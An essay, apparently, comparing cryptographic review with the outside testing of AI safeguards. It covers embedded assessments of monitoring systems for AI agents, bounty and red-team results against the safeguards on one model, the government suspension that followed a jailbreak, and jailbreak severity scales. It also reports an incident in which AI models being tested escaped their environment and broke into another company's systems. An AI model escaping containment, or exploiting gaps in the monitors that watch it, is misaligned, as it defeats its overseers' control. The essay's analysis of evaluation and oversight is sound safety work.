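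A challenge does less well on the other two questions. Participants see only the interface, and the developer sets the rules, judges the entries and writes the public account. Some bounty programmes also require participants to keep their findings confidential. Still, the 2025 challenge produced a public record of a failure, including how many people and hours it took, which is more than most private tests provide.

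### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The common labels for access, black-box and white-box, leave out much of what a reviewer needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model can also be grey-box, meaning that testers see some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Useful information includes the results of the developer's own tests and details of the safeguards. The time allowed ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days.

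A January 2026 proposal sets out three levels of access, mainly for tests of dangerous capabilities, and matches them to three phrases in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining in detail what that means.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
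| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The researchers based these matches on their own interpretation of the Code and expect the matches to change. If the matches are right, a developer can currently meet the lowest standard, confusingly called "best practice", with a black-box test and very little information.

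Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where testers miss a real danger. A tester who can study the activity inside a network can search for weaknesses more efficiently than one who sees only its answers. More time and information can also reduce false alarms, because testers can repeat a surprising result and learn whether an unusual setting caused it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels, which measures how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. AAL-1 represents best practice as of January 2026, when they published the scale, and they recommend it as a starting point for all advanced AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors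 could rule out significant deception by the company.

The two scales can give quite different results for the same review. A tester might have white-box access to a model but no way to confirm that customers will get the same model with the same safeguards. That would be AL3 access with fairly low assurance about the product. The Skipjack panel similarly saw everything about the cipher but could not vouch for the system. The assurance scale also addresses changes to a system after the review, which no amount of access at a single moment can cover. Because such changes may make a conclusion misleading within days, Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

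### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Nuclear power stations and large banks already have resident inspectors. An earlier kind of AI review gave evaluators some of this access. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic using the company's internal materials, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR still had to rely on what Anthropic chose to show or tell it.

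The first embedded assessment at a leading AI company took place in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

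METR said one of the flaws was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another left part of the agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day. An outsider with access only to the interface would have had little chance of finding either flaw. The pilot is therefore good evidence that giving a reviewer inside access reveals flaws that other methods miss, even when there is only one reviewer and the visit is short.

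The pilot did less well on publication. METR gave its 26-page report to Anthropic, and even within METR only some staff saw a redacted version. The public got a short account and, later, some details in a METR report covering several companies. The companies could not veto that report, but METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

The second embedded assessment followed a failure in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days that summer to investigate how the models had behaved. They had planned to spend two days but went back twice to clarify what they had been given and to deal with its limitations.

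They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, with help from AI agents that were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The report described these limits, so readers can discount its conclusions accordingly.

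The incident has something in common with Clipper. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the trouble began. An auditor who checked only the coverage figure could have missed the danger even if the figure was correct.

In a separate three-week review with deep access, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). Reuters reported that OpenAI has since said it patched the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026).

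These embedded assessments mostly looked at how companies supervise their own AI agents, and they examined systems already in use. The argument from cryptography is about the safeguards on models that the public will use. Outsiders have generally tested those with less access, as when private organisations and two governments tested Fable 5 before its launch. The embedded assessments show that a developer can let reviewers in without disaster, but nobody has yet published a comparison of what embedded testers and testers limited to the interface would find in the same public-facing safeguard.

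### Who pays for deep access

Reviewing a system with deep access costs more than testing it through its interface, and someone has to fund that work. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has previously said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to their models. This arrangement means the reviewer takes no money from the developer, but it depends on donors continuing to give.

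Anthropic has also chosen a commercial partner, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

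The partnership is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published the same day, which says evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business". In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a business partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, which looks like business of that kind. Accenture's people may well do careful work, but they would be evaluating a company whose products their employer helps to sell.

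Brundage and colleagues say that researchers should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the reviewers. Developers would then neither choose nor directly pay their reviewers, so they would have little reason to expect leniency in return for their money.

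The shortage of qualified reviewers also makes independence harder. METR took part in the first two embedded assessments and now has people working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a flaw, that flaw could go unnoticed at two of the leading companies. A ban on reviewers with any past connection to an AI company would worsen the shortage. Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer disclosure, rotation of staff, and a waiting period before a reviewer can join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors.

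### Secrets, security and cost

Developers have reasonable worries about letting outsiders in, starting with intellectual property. An evaluator in the office may overhear conversations, see unrelated projects or absorb an engineer's way of solving problems, and could later work for a competitor. Developers can limit this risk by keeping evaluators away from unrelated operations, restricting what they take offsite, and agreeing on waiting periods before they take certain jobs. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Employees often know more than an evaluator would and can sometimes move directly to a rival, so a well-restricted evaluator may be a smaller risk.

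The second worry is security. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven kinds of risk, from theft of the model to stolen passwords and access that nobody remembers to cancel, and rate each one for six types of access. Evaluators can also become targets. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

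Working onsite can reduce this risk. The evaluators use the developer's computers, so nobody has to send weights or passwords to another organisation's network. The developer can also record what they do, limit them to the systems they need, and withdraw access quickly. Anderson's model gave the best result when testers had a design that attackers lacked, and these controls are meant to preserve that advantage.

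But controls that protect secrets can weaken a review. A developer that supervises every interview, or inspects the evaluators' notes before they leave the building, may discourage staff from speaking freely and learn what the evaluators suspect. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should get any information they ask for unless the developer can give a specific reason for refusing. The developer could redact sensitive details from the published report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

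Anything an evaluator writes down might also come out later in court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A contract can require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand when the law allows it, but cannot remove the risk. Some developers might ask for a clause that lets them stop publication of the findings. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company publish good results and withhold bad ones, which would leave a record of very little value.

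The last worry is that an assessment takes up the time of engineers, security staff and lawyers, and may delay other work. Standard contracts and a single coordinator for the visit would help. But OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a review that prevented even one such incident could easily save more time and money than it took. Nobody has enough data to say how often a review would prevent one.

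### Legal duties and voluntary promises

The clearest duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from the EU. Its AI Act binds developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models there, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test their models. Exceptions include a model that is as safe as one already assessed, and a developer that searches for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

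Charnock and colleagues also list Illinois's SB 315 among the regulatory requirements for outside review. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply. The audit need not come before any particular release, though, and an auditor could check compliance without trying to defeat a safeguard. California's SB 53 also requires published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a developer that violates its own.

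Laws that rely on companies' safety frameworks are only as demanding as those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Seven scored zero even for involving an internal auditor. The frameworks often leave outside review to the company's judgement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

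Federal testing in the United States is still voluntary, even after the president's executive order of 2 June 2026. The auditor hiring that the White House announced for December is also voluntary, because it rests on a pledge by companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Some AI companies' chief executives have promised evaluators more access than the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with continuing access, desks in its offices and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR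 team had begun to receive this access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four pilot assessors. Transluce will spend six weeks onsite reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo will have six people onsite for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

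Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilots fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, outsiders learned of the problem more than three months before the pilot was due to end.

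## What counts as a break

Apollo's complaint about OpenAI's pilot concerned access, but even a reviewer with full access has to know what counts as a failure. The fourth premise assumes that reviewers do. Cryptographers have a definition that usually settles whether a scheme is broken, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. In June 2026, the US government forced a commercial model offline over a finding that its developer considered minor.

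### Goal, attacker and work factor

The designer of an authentication scheme claims that a particular kind of attacker needs at least a certain amount of work, called the work factor, to reach a particular goal. For example, the attacker might know the whole design and have recordings of a million earlier exchanges, and the goal might be to answer a new challenge correctly without the key. Designers usually set the work factor at the work needed to try every key. A break is a method that reaches the goal, under the stated conditions, with less work than the designer claimed.

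Some breaks are only theoretical. The best attack on AES is four times faster than trying every key, but it would still take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years at 94 billion steps a second, the speed Nohl and colleagues estimated for searching MIFARE Classic keys. Nobody needs to replace AES because of it, but cryptographers publish such results because a small shortcut sometimes leads to a larger one. The attack on SIKE, by contrast, was practical from the start. Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a cipher, as they did with Skipjack, to learn how much security margin the full version has.

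Other people can check these results without the designer's agreement. If an attack is practical, they run it and see whether the recovered key works. If it is theoretical, they follow the argument and count the steps, or try the method on a smaller version of the cipher. ETSI could object to the word "backdoor", but anyone with the published algorithm and a graphics card could search TEA1's keys.

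Whether an attack counts as a break does not depend on how much harm it could do. A method of copying car keys breaks the scheme whether the cars are new or worthless, and people can argue separately about how to respond. In AI, people usually mix the question of whether a safeguard is broken with the question of how to respond.

### What AI developers measure

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of AI models seldom produce anything like a work factor. The usual result is the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of attempts. On a ten-attempt test, a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth both count as failures, although the attacker needed ten times as many attempts for the second.

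Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports success rates, counts of attempts and hours of effort. The main cybersecurity safeguard has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity in all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two verdicts together determine whether the exchange is blocked. The table lists the main tests of this safeguard before release.

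| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty participants | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, perhaps 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for single tasks |
| Private bounty participants | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful requests, then some multi-step tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
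| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, five more on another method | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns for each task | 5% of tasks completed |

Anthropic listed several weaknesses in the bounty results. Participants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, and identity checks limited how many people attacked Fable 5 itself. The automated attacker's 5% may also make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because Anthropic had trained its classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated systems.

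The closest thing to a work factor in the document is Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Anthropic did not define survival precisely, as a cipher's designer would have had to do in advance. If surviving means refusing every harmful request, the UK institute had defeated the safeguards within hours. If it means preventing a universal jailbreak, the institute's result was compatible with the claim, although its method worked on more than one kind of request.

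The goal is also hard to state. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5 should block "prohibited use", which includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, and "high-risk dual use", which covers work that both attackers and legitimate testers do, such as developing exploits. It also blocks many "low-risk dual use" requests and is meant to allow "benign" ones, such as debugging.

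The classifiers block some harmless and low-risk requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may get answers to requests in this margin without getting anything dangerous, much as the attack on Skipjack broke 31 of its 32 rounds. The number of rounds in Skipjack was clear to everyone, but the edge of Fable 5's margin is less definite. Finding a software flaw is low-risk or high-risk depending on whether other widely available models can find it too, so the same answer can be a serious failure one month and acceptable the next.

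### What a thousand hours can show

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* an hour. The chance that they find none in *N* hours is then

exp(−*rN*),

which is about 5% when *rN* = 3. A thousand fruitless hours therefore make it unlikely that *r* is above 0.003, or one jailbreak every 333 hours. That is a weak guarantee. Ten people working full time put in 333 hours in less than a week. Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If one in every million of 200 million users spent five hours trying to jailbreak it, together they would match the whole public bounty.

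This calculation also assumes that future attackers will be no better than the testers. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, gives a reason to doubt this. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours on its defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February the UK institute developed a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The two companies' safeguards differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but hours spent testing with old methods are poor evidence of how long a safeguard will withstand a new one. The institute warned that the time it had spent on Fable 5 did not measure the safeguards' relative robustness.

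Such tests are better for comparisons. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards and 73% against Opus 4.7, so Fable 5 was much harder for that attacker. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none got it to comply with a single harmful cyber request, so someone who copies a known jailbreak will probably fail.

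Confidence in AES also comes from failed attempts to break it, but cryptographers have spent more than 25 years attacking the same public design. Fable 5's testers had weeks, many of them attacked a slightly different system, and Anthropic added a new classifier within a month of launch.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after the thousands of hours of red-teaming described earlier. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and met no objection.

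Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, promptly told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call planned for another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

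Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. By about 10 p.m., it had shut both models down for everyone. The US government had never before stepped in to limit the release of a leading AI model.

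Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

### Anthropic's case and the government's

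Anthropic's strongest argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its first statement, it said that the vulnerabilities demonstrated to it were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that in its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one exploit. Anthropic had also said at launch that some narrow jailbreaks were inevitable. It argued that if one such finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

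Outside specialists largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that the researchers had obtained ordinary help with defending software. Anthropic chose to show her the Amazon report, so this was hardly a formal independent review. But CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of other cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the order. The signatories wrote that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results, and that Fable 5's safeguards were notorious for blocking harmless work.

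The government was worried about the model behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had itself described its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was the same model with protections added. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports a post in which David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the administration's account. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". By this reasoning, officials did not have to wait for someone to use the jailbreak in an attack. They could ask for a pause, see how far the method went, and restore access once Anthropic had a fix.

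The order may have had other motives. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a long feud between the company and the administration. Some observers thought the feud explained the order, but Sacks denied any connection.

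Anthropic was probably right about the answers that Amazon obtained. Its comparison with other models is the kind of evidence a cryptographer would want, and the experts make the same point in their letter. But tests on simple, known vulnerabilities cannot show what else the technique might have unlocked. Finding out would have required trying it on tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do. Cryptographers rarely face this uncertainty, because an attack that recovers keys from a cipher generally works on any key. The government seems to have published no evidence that the technique went further, though it needed such evidence to justify an order affecting hundreds of millions of people.

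Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only the one technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks variations on it. The classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that another part of the Commerce Department had found inadequate.

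CAISI's assessment does not seem to be public, so outsiders learned its verdict from Anthropic, the company under review. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said only that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

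### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to judge jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale uses four axes to place a jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

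| Axis | What it measures | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A technique that leaves most of the work to the model |
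| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A technique that is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may not lower this level but may raise it, for instance because the developer has no quick fix or because the jailbreak exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

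Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the jailbreak would rate zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

TEA1's weakness also became much easier to exploit as computers improved, but the number of possible keys stayed at 2³². The severity scale has no such fixed quantity. Each report would be more useful to cryptographers if it recorded what the model did and how much effort that took, and gave the severity separately with a date.

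The moving baseline can also lower a jailbreak's severity rating when the safeguards haven't changed. SC Media reported at the launch that Anthropic expected other companies to release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months. If one did, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be rated less severe even though attackers would be better equipped. The lower rating makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw Fable 5, since withdrawal would then achieve little, but it is a misleading measure of how well Fable 5's safeguards work.

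The discoverability axis would trouble a cryptographer more. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so secrecy lowers the rating, whereas Kerckhoffs's principle requires assuming that the enemy will find out. Anthropic has a practical reason for including the axis, because a jailbreak that is spreading online needs a faster response than one known to a single researcher. Even so, a leak may raise a confidential jailbreak's rating from low to much higher overnight, even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

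The floor rule stops a developer from marking down a finished score, but the developer still chooses the four numbers that produce it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored zero or very little for capability gain. Officials who believed that it opened up a cyberweapon would have scored it much higher. Even with the scale, the two sides might have had the same argument about the capability gain score.

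CNAS would have the government do the assessment instead. Under its proposal, published four days before Fable 5's return was announced, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models. They would rate how universal it is, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people can obtain it. They would also rate its depth, meaning whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out. Trying variations would address the main gap in the Fable 5 evidence. But the government was also a party to that dispute, so an assessor independent of both sides would be more convincing.

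### Counting the attacker's computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues tried to give AI something closer to a work factor. They counted the arithmetic operations that an attack needs, including those of any second model that helps to write the prompts. For a language model with *N* weights that processes *L* tokens, or pieces of text, the count is roughly

*C* = 2*NL*.

A model with seven billion weights performs about 3.5 trillion operations to handle 250 tokens. The researchers measured how many operations an attack had used, on average, by the time it had succeeded on half of the harmful requests in a test set.

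Researchers tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack, allowing up to ten attempts per request. The results for one family of models show that a success rate can hide how much computation an attack takes. Going from half a billion weights to seven billion increased the computation needed for an attack that uses the model's internals from 20 trillion operations to about 400 trillion. An attack using ready-made templates went only from 8 trillion to 23 trillion, and it still succeeded on 94% of requests against the larger model. An attacker would choose the template attack, so the larger model took only about three times as much computation to defeat.

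Extra training did not always help. In another model family, the final version took half as much computation to defeat with the low-compute attack as an earlier stage of the same model. One model with additional safety training became more vulnerable to the sophisticated attack than the original, though it resisted the other attacks somewhat better. The computation needed to get past that model also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, and was lowest for cybercrime. A single success rate for the whole model would have hidden this variation.

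These attacks take very little computation by cryptographic standards. Twenty-three trillion operations is between 2⁴⁴ and 2⁴⁵, and even a search for a 48-bit key takes far more, because testing each key takes many operations. The measurements are also only upper limits on the computation an attacker needs. None of the three attacks was adapted to a particular defence, and a better attack might need even less. A cipher's designer makes a claim about every possible attack, and others can refute it by finding one exception.

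Computation is also an incomplete measure for a closed model. An attacker needs skilled people and working accounts, and may lose the accounts if the developer notices the attempts. Trajectory Labs' five days of work would add little to a count of operations. The study relied on an automated judge, treated every success as equally harmful, and left the leading closed models for later work. Still, anyone can repeat the measurements on the same open models, and a rival's new release will not lower the number of operations.

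### A proof about filters

Officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to give Fable 5 guardrails that nobody could bypass. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some models, no filter outside the model can guarantee this.

Their main theorem is about filters that check prompts. It states that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. One proposed version requires squaring a number *t* times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Extra computers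 do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. A model with enough time can open the puzzle, but a faster filter has to classify the prompt before it can do so.

The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is fairly realistic. Developers want filters to use little compute, and if a trusted filter were as capable as the model, they could use it instead of the model. The model in the proof is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues built it specially and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. Two further theorems cover filters with far more computing time, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key.

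Another theorem covers filters that check answers, and it applies even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It relies on a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access directly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out filtering when harm is easy to recognise in an answer, as with a complete piece of ransomware.

The theorems rule out a general method of building outside filters that is guaranteed to work for every model. They therefore do not show that anyone can break Fable 5, or how much effort that would take. Ball and colleagues defend the value of such results by citing a seemingly contrived flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That example is a good reason to take theoretical weaknesses seriously, though it does not show how often they lead to practical attacks.

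The results also do not rule out safeguards that examine the model's internals. The first stage of Fable 5's defence does this, so the theorem about prompt filters does not directly apply to it. But access to the internals does not guarantee security, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found when their probe failed against adapted prompts.

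## Reporting and repairing flaws

The argument's fifth premise is that reviewers can report the flaws they find and that someone can then repair them. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, promptly told the company. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such connection. Security researchers and manufacturers have argued over reporting for decades, and two of their disputes over secret authentication schemes went to court, with opposite results.

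### Full, coordinated and suppressed disclosure

In full disclosure, the finder of a flaw publishes it without warning the maker. Users learn of the danger immediately, but so do attackers, and nobody has a repair ready. Coordinated disclosure, which many researchers call responsible disclosure, gives the maker time to repair the flaw before it is published. Disclosure is suppressed when the maker knows about the flaw but a court order, a contract or pressure on the finder prevents everyone else from learning about it.

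Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a professor of information security, described the usual practice of coordinated disclosure in a 2013 paper quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2013). Researchers typically give a maker six weeks to deal with a software flaw and six months for a hardware flaw, though they may wait longer if the flaw is very serious and has no simple fix. They set the publication date at the start and keep to it regardless of what the maker has done, because a maker with no deadline has little reason to hurry. For this reason, Carolina and Paterson thought coordinated disclosure was arguably more responsible than saying nothing in public.

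When the maker cannot meet the deadline, publication reveals the flaw to attackers while people are still using the affected products, as happened with contactless cards and could have happened with car keys.

### NXP and Volkswagen go to court

Both cases, MIFARE Classic and Megamos Crypto, involved Radboud University in the Netherlands. The dates below come from a 2008 Radboud University press release, an article in Communications of the ACM and, for the August 2015 publication, the conference's web page for the paper by Verdult and colleagues.

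| | MIFARE Classic | Megamos Crypto |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers told the chip's maker | March 2008 | November 2012 |
| Planned publication | October 2008 | August 2013 |
| Who went to court | NXP, the chip's maker | Volkswagen, which used the chip in its cars |
| Ruling | 18 July 2008, for the researchers | 25 June 2013, for Volkswagen |
| Publication | October 2008 | August 2015 |

NXP argued that the MIFARE paper would help criminals break into secure buildings and travel without paying, and that some of its customers would need years to change their systems. Radboud replied that it had told NXP and the Dutch government about the flaws in confidence in March and had withheld the details since. According to SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008), the researchers also pointed out that clones of the chip had been available since 2004, so other people evidently knew how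 it worked. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that the university had offered to let an arbitrator choose the publication date, but NXP refused.

The court in Arnhem started from the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. A party seeking to restrict that right must convincingly demonstrate a pressing social need. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the judge held that the researchers had acted with due care and that people could protect themselves only if they knew about the chip's defects. The judge also held that any damage would result from NXP's decision to make a deficient chip, not from the article about it.

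NXP was right that publication would make attacks easier. Software that could crack the cards was available by 23 October, a few weeks after the paper came out, according to *Kwetsbaarheden Mifare Classic chips in toegangspassen*, a Dutch report on the chips in access passes. The judge's distinction between the defect and the article settles who was to blame, but it did not help a building manager with thousands of the old cards still in use that autumn.

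In the Megamos case, the warning had to pass through a long supply chain. The French company Thales had designed the cipher and licensed it to EM Microelectronic, which sold chips to Delphi, which built immobilisers for Volkswagen and other carmakers. The researchers told EM and offered to help with a replacement, but heard little back. Volkswagen learned of the paper on 23 May 2013, less than three months before the conference. One of the researchers, Flavio Garcia, had moved to the University of Birmingham that February, so Volkswagen could sue in England.

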